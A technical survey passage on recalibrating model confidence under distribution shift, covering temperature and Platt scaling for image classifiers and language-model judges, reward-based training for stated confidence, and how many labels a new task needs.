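Wang, Chen and Su (2024), in *Domain-Adaptive and Subgroup-Specific Cascaded Temperature Regression for Out-of-Distribution Calibration*, adapt temperatures to each test set and to groups of inputs within it. They transform the validation images in many ways to make labelled practice sets, and summarise each set by the averages and variances of its predicted probabilities. A network learns to turn these summaries into temperatures, one for each predicted class and one for each of ten confidence levels. It can then set temperatures for an unlabelled test set from that set's summary.

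For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, this lowered the ECE on a corrupted test set from 37.6% without correction to 6.3%, compared with 17.0% for one temperature fitted on noisy validation images. Results were mixed for a classifier trained on handwritten digits. On digits from the US postal service, the ECE fell from 22.6% to 4.5%. On house numbers, it fell from 11.9% to 5.0%, but a temperature fitted on noisy images lowered it to 0.8%. These figures need some caution because the paper's comparison of the method's components gives the full method an ECE of 3.2% on the corrupted set, while the main results give 6.3%.

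### When the same outputs mean different accuracies

All these methods produce the same result for two test sets with the same outputs and features. Shifts A and B are such a pair. The logit gap is 3.5 in both, but accuracy is 0.80 under A and 0.60 under B.

ACE requires a hard set. On CIFAR-10, Zou and colleagues used one with chance-level accuracy, which for two classes means equal numbers of right and wrong predictions. The best temperature on such a set is infinite, so the T_hard term disappears and the combined temperature is 1.82/α. The uncorrected confidence falls only from 0.98 to 0.97, so α is 0.99. The correct values of α would be 0.72 for A and 0.21 for B.

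SAC picks the distorted validation set on which the network's average confidence is closest to 0.97. The result depends on the network's accuracy on that set. The table assumes that the logit gap on that set is also 3.5. Negative numbers mean underconfidence.

| Correction | Temperature | Confidence | Overconfidence under A | Overconfidence under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen temperature | 1.82 | 0.87 | 7 points | 27 points |
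| ACE | 1.84 | 0.87 | 7 points | 27 points |
| SAC, if accuracy on the matched set is 0.80 | 2.52 | 0.80 | 0 | 20 points |
| SAC, if accuracy on the matched set is 0.60 | 8.63 | 0.60 | −20 points | 0 |

ATC would also give the same accuracy estimate for A and B.

The renditions and the adversarial images are nearly a real pair of this kind. The ResNet's average confidence fell almost equally on both, which gives weights of about 0.71 and 0.68, so ACE applied almost the same correction to each. After correction, the ECE was 6.7% on one set and 38.1% on the other.

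New subtypes cause the same problem, even when nobody has selected the images for difficulty. Su and colleagues found that, for the same loss of accuracy, confidence falls less on new subtypes than on corrupted images. So if new subtypes and pixelated images give the same average confidence, the network is probably less accurate on the new subtypes, which would make the temperature that SAC borrows from the pixelated images too low.

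Garg and colleagues tested whether the relation between confidence and accuracy carries over from one kind of shift to another. On Living-17, they used labelled data from shifts within the familiar subtypes to fit a line that predicts accuracy from the fall in confidence. On new subtypes, its predictions were off by 13.3 points on average, compared with 24.4 without the fitted line and 10.2 for ATC. They also constructed a two-feature problem in which ATC estimates accuracy exactly, but overestimates it when the informative feature has a narrower range in the target data.

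Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification*, object that adaptive methods need either real target data or a good simulation of it. They instead change the training. In each pass through the data, they remove fine detail from a random share of the training images and adjust any update that would worsen calibration on the unfiltered images. They report a 40% reduction in calibration error on tissue slides from the Camelyon17 collection. Their method doesn't need to estimate accuracy from the test outputs, but it assumes instead that the shift mainly alters fine visual detail.

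## Does recalibration carry over between tasks for language models?

Most of the evidence so far comes from image classifiers whose task stays the same while the images change. A language model does many tasks, and an engineer may fit a recalibration map on school mathematics, then use it on summaries or program code. In the largest test of such transfer, a temperature fitted on another task usually improved calibration, but Platt scaling fitted on another task made it worse in about a third of cases. A temperature fitted on 16 labelled examples from the new task did best, though only slightly better than one fitted on other tasks.

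### What confidence means for a language model

A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Each step is a classification whose classes are the tokens in the model's vocabulary. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the token "B" is the confidence in answer B, and temperature scaling works as it does for classifying photographs. Free-text answers are harder because the same answer can have many wordings, each with its own probability.

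Current models also tend to put nearly all the probability on one token. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) reports logit margins so large that the differences between them are mostly noise, and argues that temperature scaling can't repair such scores. A high enough temperature could still lower the average confidence to match the accuracy, but right and wrong answers would get about the same confidence.

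An engineer can instead ask the model to state the probability that its answer is right. This doesn't require the logits, which many companies don't provide. To recalibrate a stated confidence c, the engineer computes its log-odds, ln(c/(1 − c)), and uses them as the logit in temperature or Platt scaling. A confidence of 0.95 has log-odds of 2.94, so a temperature of 2 lowers it to 0.81. If the model is right only 5% of the time, the engineer needs the constant in Platt scaling, because a temperature can't move a probability from above 0.5 to below it.

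A change of task is a dataset shift because the inputs of different tasks, such as maths problems and dialogues to summarise, hardly overlap. The accuracy at a given confidence score can also change. For example, a model might be right on 90% of the arithmetic answers it scores at 0.9 but on only half of the trivia answers with the same score.

The same model can be overconfident on one task and underconfident on another. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, by asking for an answer and a probability on 200 multiple-choice questions of four kinds. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on spatial puzzles and on recalling exact words from books. It was slightly underconfident on questions it had no way to answer, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. A recalibration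 map that lowered its confidence enough to correct the puzzles would make it more underconfident on these unanswerable questions. Claude Opus 4.6, which tied for the best Brier score, was underconfident on all four kinds. With only 50 questions of each kind, the smaller gaps between confidence and accuracy are uncertain.

### Thirteen judges and eight tasks

The judges that Afrin and Shihab studied receive a reference answer along with the answer they score. The score therefore measures how well a judge can grade, which should be easier than judging whether its own answer is right.

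1. Take 40 items from each of eight tasks: school mathematics, multiple-choice knowledge, finding answers in a passage, two kinds of yes-or-no question, summarising dialogues, writing code, and questions that invite common misconceptions.
2. Have a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, answer every item, and label each answer right or wrong by a fixed rule, such as running the code's unit tests.
3. Ask the judge for a number between 0 and 1 for how correct each answer is.
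4. Fit a map on 24 items from one task and test it on 24 items from another. The new task's other 16 items serve as a small labelled sample.

The 1,176 transfers include a main set of 448, from eight judges with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters, each tested on all 56 ordered pairs of tasks. Four newer judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters add 224, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 adds 56. The remaining 448 repeat the main set with answers from a second small model, Llama-3.2-1B.

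The table gives the averages for the main set. The last column is the share of transfers in which applying the map gave a worse Brier score than no correction, with a 95% confidence interval.

| Correction | Fitted on | Brier score | ECE (%) | Worse than no correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.414 | 39.3 | – |
| Temperature | one other task | 0.267 | 28.1 | 13% (2–26) |
| Platt scaling | one other task | 0.362 | 37.1 | 34% (18–48) |
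| Isotonic regression | one other task | 0.336 | 34.9 | 33% (18–46) |
| Temperature | seven other tasks | 0.251 | 27.1 | 17% (3–37) |
| Temperature | 16 labels from the new task | 0.243 | 25.4 | 9% (0–24) |
| Platt scaling | 16 labels from the new task | 0.278 | 25.7 | 12% (0–31) |

Most of the large improvement from every temperature probably came from pulling overconfident scores towards one half. Forecasting 50% for every answer gives a Brier score of 0.25. The judges' raw scores did much worse than that, and the best correction barely beat it. The judges also separated right from wrong answers poorly. Their average AUROC, the chance that a random right answer gets a higher score than a random wrong one, was 0.61, compared with 0.5 for guessing. No temperature can change the AUROC.

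Platt scaling did more harm than temperature scaling because its constant term carries the old task's accuracy over to the new one. With 24 examples, a fifth of the fits had a slope below 0.01, so they gave every answer nearly the same probability, close to the accuracy on the old task. If that accuracy was 90% and accuracy on the new task is 30%, the Brier score is 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.7 × 0.81 = 0.57. A temperature that is too high only moves scores towards 0.5, where the Brier score is 0.25.

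The case for using the 16 new labels is weaker than the order of the table suggests, because the intervals for the three kinds of temperature overlap almost completely. But when Afrin and Shihab repeated the analysis with ten random splits of the items, the temperature fitted on the new task was best or tied for best every time. With the second answer model, this temperature was worse than no correction in 5% of transfers, compared with 8% for a temperature from one other task and 24% for Platt scaling.

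Platt scaling fitted on another task hurt stronger judges more. The four newer judges began with a better Brier score of 0.299, and scaling from another task raised it to 0.317, doing harm in 55% of transfers. Fitting on 16 labels from the new task instead lowered it to 0.181, clearly better than always forecasting 50%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, scaling from another task raised the score from 0.232 to 0.284, while fitting on 16 labels from the new task lowered it to 0.180 without harm in any transfer. Afrin and Shihab call the trend suggestive, since it rests on five judges. It agrees with the results on satellite images, where a frozen temperature did little for networks that were already close to calibrated.

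The study is a preprint, and its experiment has other limits. One test item changes a transfer's accuracy by about four percentage points, and the 448 transfers reuse only 64 combinations of judge and task, so only the averages mean much. Models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters wrote all the answers, and their mistakes may differ from those of current systems. The right-or-wrong labels for summaries and misconceptions are rough. One judge failed to give a readable number for 21% of answers, and these were counted as 0.5.

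### Can a team see the failure coming?

There is only weak evidence that the accuracy gap between the old and new tasks predicts how Platt scaling will perform, though it seems reasonable to distrust a map when the gap is large, because by the bound derived earlier the calibration error is at least the fall in accuracy minus the fall in mean confidence. Afrin and Shihab estimated the gap from 16 labelled items per task and found a correlation of 0.25 with the change in Brier score that Platt scaling caused, with a confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.55. With the second answer model, the correlation was 0.09. Computing the gap from all the labels, including those used for the test, would have given 0.44, so reusing labels can make the gap look like a much better predictor than it is.

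The judge's uncorrected Brier score on the same 16 items was a better warning. It predicted the error after recalibration with both answer models.

Afrin and Shihab also turned the bound into a formal test that rejects a recalibration map only when chance can't explain the gap. With 16 labels, the allowance for chance is so large that the test never rejected a map. Even with 1,024 labels, it caught only 13% of the maps whose calibration error was above 10 points. A team that has to collect labels for such a test would do better to use them to fit a temperature.

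### Accepting and rejecting answers

Systems often use a judge's score to decide whether to accept an answer or abstain. Afrin and Shihab tested this use with a threshold of 0.5 and a penalty of 0.5 for each abstention. They fitted one Platt map on pooled data from the seven other tasks and applied it to every answer in the new task. The share of accepted answers fell from 0.74 to 0.37, and the average penalty rose from 0.507 to 0.728. The map improved the average Brier score in the main transfers, but in this test it pushed many scores below the threshold.

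Abstaining on every answer costs 0.5, so the uncorrected judges were already no better than having no judge. The second reported cost, 0.728, is also hard to reconcile with the cost rule. A threshold of 0.5 suits a system in which an accepted mistake costs 1. If that is the cost here, abstaining on 63% of answers and getting all the others wrong would cost only 0.63 × 0.5 + 0.37 = 0.685. The fall in accepted answers doesn't depend on the cost rule.

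*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) also moved thresholds between tasks, using abstention thresholds set to keep the error rate below a chosen level. With thresholds from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, models answered 28.8% of the questions in ARC, a set of school science questions. With thresholds fitted on ARC itself, they answered 69.5%. When thresholds were moved between two sets of open trivia questions, the models answered nothing, but they also answered nothing when the threshold was fitted on the new dataset's own labels. The chosen error level was probably out of reach there with either threshold, so the result may not show, as the paper claims, that thresholds don't carry over between such datasets.

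Si and colleagues found in 2022 that a temperature fitted on one question set could work tolerably on another when accuracy stayed about the same. Newer results are also mixed. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) trained a confidence predictor on a model's internal states and found no stable gain when it moved between factual, logical and mathematical questions. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested a method based on agreement between answers. The version that takes token probabilities as input was well calibrated on its own distribution, but worse than the raw probabilities when moved between mathematics datasets. A version with a learned first stage held up better, with an ECE of 8% under a change of language, compared with 14% for the raw probabilities.

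### Training models to state calibrated confidence

Another approach builds calibration into the model's training, in the hope that the model learns to recognise its own uncertainty in general. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, trained two models, with 7 and 30 billion parameters, on 30,000 mathematics problems. The model writes one confidence before it starts reasoning and another after it has answered. A program checks the answer, and reinforcement learning, which makes highly rewarded outputs more likely, uses the reward

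$$R = c + f + \bigl[1-(p_{\text{before}}-\bar{c})^2\bigr] + \bigl[1-(p_{\text{after}}-c)^2\bigr].$$

Here c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, f is 1 if the response has the required format, and c̄ is the share of right answers among several attempts at the same problem. If the model solves three of eight attempts, the target for the first confidence is 0.375 in all eight, and the target for the second is 1 in the three successful attempts and 0 in the rest. Both terms are Brier scores with the sign reversed, so the model's reward is highest when it gives true probabilities.

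The table gives the ECE, in per cent, of the second confidence and of the same model trained only to answer correctly. GPQA has graduate-level science questions, TriviaQA has trivia, and SimpleQA has short factual questions that both models nearly always got wrong.

| Test set | 7B accuracy | 7B, correctness only | 7B, CALIBER | 30B accuracy | 30B, correctness only | 30B, CALIBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
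| Mathematics | 78.0 | 21.1 | 2.8 | 81.7 | 16.2 | 2.2 |
| TriviaQA | 63.0 | 31.7 | 8.2 | 57.0 | 41.8 | 11.1 |
| GPQA | 38.2 | 60.9 | 9.3 | 58.0 | 40.0 | 2.5 |
| SimpleQA | 5.0 | 78.9 | 29.6 | 4.9 | 94.2 | 39.9 |

The training helped on every test set, including three unrelated to the training data, but the error still grew as the questions got harder. On SimpleQA, forecasting 5% for every answer would give a Brier score of about 0.05, which is better than CALIBER's scores of 0.16 and 0.21. Accuracy doesn't fully explain the error, because the larger model was about equally accurate on GPQA and TriviaQA but had over four times the ECE on TriviaQA. The mathematics results are slightly too favorable, since Finlay and colleagues used the same problems to choose which stage of training to report.

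They also ran a version with the two targets swapped. For the smaller model, the swap barely changed the ECE on mathematics, from 2.8% to 2.4%, but raised it from 29.6% to 52.9% on SimpleQA. A test on source data would have ranked the two training methods in the wrong order.

Guo and colleagues saw that late in training, image classifiers gained a little accuracy but became worse calibrated. In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) find the same pattern in fine-tuning, meaning further training on one task.

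1. Fine-tune the model until its ECE on validation data is lowest, and keep a frozen copy of that early model.
2. Compute an average feature vector for each answer class from the early model, giving more weight to examples on which it was confident of the right answer. An example's closeness to these averages gives a second set of probabilities.
3. Train with the usual loss plus two penalties, one for departing from the early model's probabilities and one for departing from the second set.

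They fine-tuned Llama3-8B on ARC-Easy, the easier part of the ARC science questions, and tested it on three other datasets. The table gives ECE in per cent. IB-EDL is an earlier method that trains a model to limit the evidence it assigns to an answer.

| Test set | Ordinary fine-tuning | IB-EDL | Early-model penalties | Accuracy with the penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (source) | 6.5 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 92.7 |
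| SciQ, science questions | 6.7 | 3.2 | 2.5 | 92.2 |
| ARC-Challenge, harder science | 18.3 | 11.1 | 9.3 | 77.6 |
| CommonsenseQA | 25.4 | 16.1 | 12.5 | 73.1 |

The penalties roughly halved the calibration error on the two harder sets. The error stayed low on SciQ, where accuracy hardly changed, and was much higher where accuracy fell by 15 to 20 points. With the same method, a model fine-tuned directly on ARC-Challenge had an ECE of 3.6% there, nearly six points lower than the model fine-tuned on the easier questions.

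Neither study compares its method with a temperature fitted on the source task and carried over, so neither shows that trained confidence transfers better than a frozen map. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that comparison. Ni and colleagues attach a small network to Qwen3 models and train it to predict correctness from the attempts that the main model makes during its own training. As a control, they fit the same kind of network on attempts by the finished model. Both networks learned from mathematics problems. The one trained on the whole history was better, and its lead grew on factual questions. Ni and colleagues argue that early training contains more mistakes to learn from. However, the control is much more flexible than a temperature and may overfit the mathematics more.

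Updating a model can also cause a shift. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (Wang, Hofweber and colleagues, 2026) tested confidence estimators on later stages of the same model's training. It singled out questions that one stage got right and another got wrong, where judging the question's difficulty doesn't help. For Marin 8B on Jeopardy questions, a method that measures how consistently the model gives the same answer had an AUROC of 0.886 on all questions, close to the 0.890 of an estimator trained on the later stages. On the questions whose outcome had changed, the consistency method scored 0.760 and the trained estimator 0.825. Estimators trained only on earlier stages also fell short on these questions. A team that keeps its recalibration map after updating the model may miss this problem if it checks only the score on all questions.

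### How many labels does the new task need?

Many researchers avoid the question of transfer by refitting. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) fits a separate temperature for each model on every dataset and argues that this is necessary and adds little overhead.

*Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) measures how many labels recalibration needs. The model, Laya, answers questions of fixed types, such as choosing from a list or giving a score, and the study fits a separate recalibration map for each type. Temperature scaling reached an average ECE of 8.9% with ten labels per type, but improved only to 7.8% with 320. Platt scaling overtook it at about 40 labels and ended at 4.6%. Isotonic regression needed 80 labels to match the error that temperature scaling reached with ten.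 This fits the result for the main set of judges, where temperature scaling did better than Platt scaling with 16 labels.

Whether a few labels help depends on how large the calibration error is. An estimate of accuracy has a standard error of up to 12.5 points with 16 labels and up to 2.5 points with 400. The judges' scores had an ECE of 39%, so even a rough correction helped, but a map that is already within a few points of the right answer could easily get worse. Laya's case is in between, and an audit of the model, *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), recommends a few hundred labels from each new domain. It also finds that a rule's guarantee held in only 20 of 40 cases when the rule took the estimate from those labels at face value, but in 39 when it left a margin for chance.

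The mix of labels matters as well as their number. *Fear Is Not Always Fear* (2026) recalibrates emotion detectors that move from one collection of texts to another. For one collection, about 50 random labels worked nearly as well as the full set. Another needed more random labels because small samples often contained no examples of rare emotions. When the sample was guaranteed to include both positive and negative examples, 25 labels were enough. On a third collection, more labels hardly reduced the error, so the error wasn't caused by having too few labels.

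The labels also have to come from the data the system will be used on. *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* (2026) sets a separate threshold for each of several African languages, with a target of 90% coverage. With 20 labels per language, average coverage was on target, but single runs varied by about six points. With 200 labels, they varied by two points. For Moroccan Arabic, coverage was 90% when the labels and test data came from random splits of the same dataset, but fell to 80% when the labels came from its official development set and the test data from its official test set.

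*SupportCal* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) recalibrates a model without labels by using its pretrained version as a reference. Post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, often makes a model more overconfident than its pretrained version, so the method chooses a temperature that brings the two versions' probabilities closer together. It gives full weight to examples on which both versions pick the same answer and less weight to the others, because weighting all examples fully can push the temperature so high that the model becomes underconfident. The method assumes that the pretrained version is reasonably calibrated on the new task, which a team can't check without labels.

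On some tasks, neither labels nor a reference model can make the confidence scores useful. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) reports that on very hard biomedical questions, the AUROC of language models' confidence fell to about 0.5, so right answers tended to score no higher than wrong ones. Labels from the new task could then be used to estimate the model's overall accuracy, but the best recalibration map would assign that accuracy to every answer.
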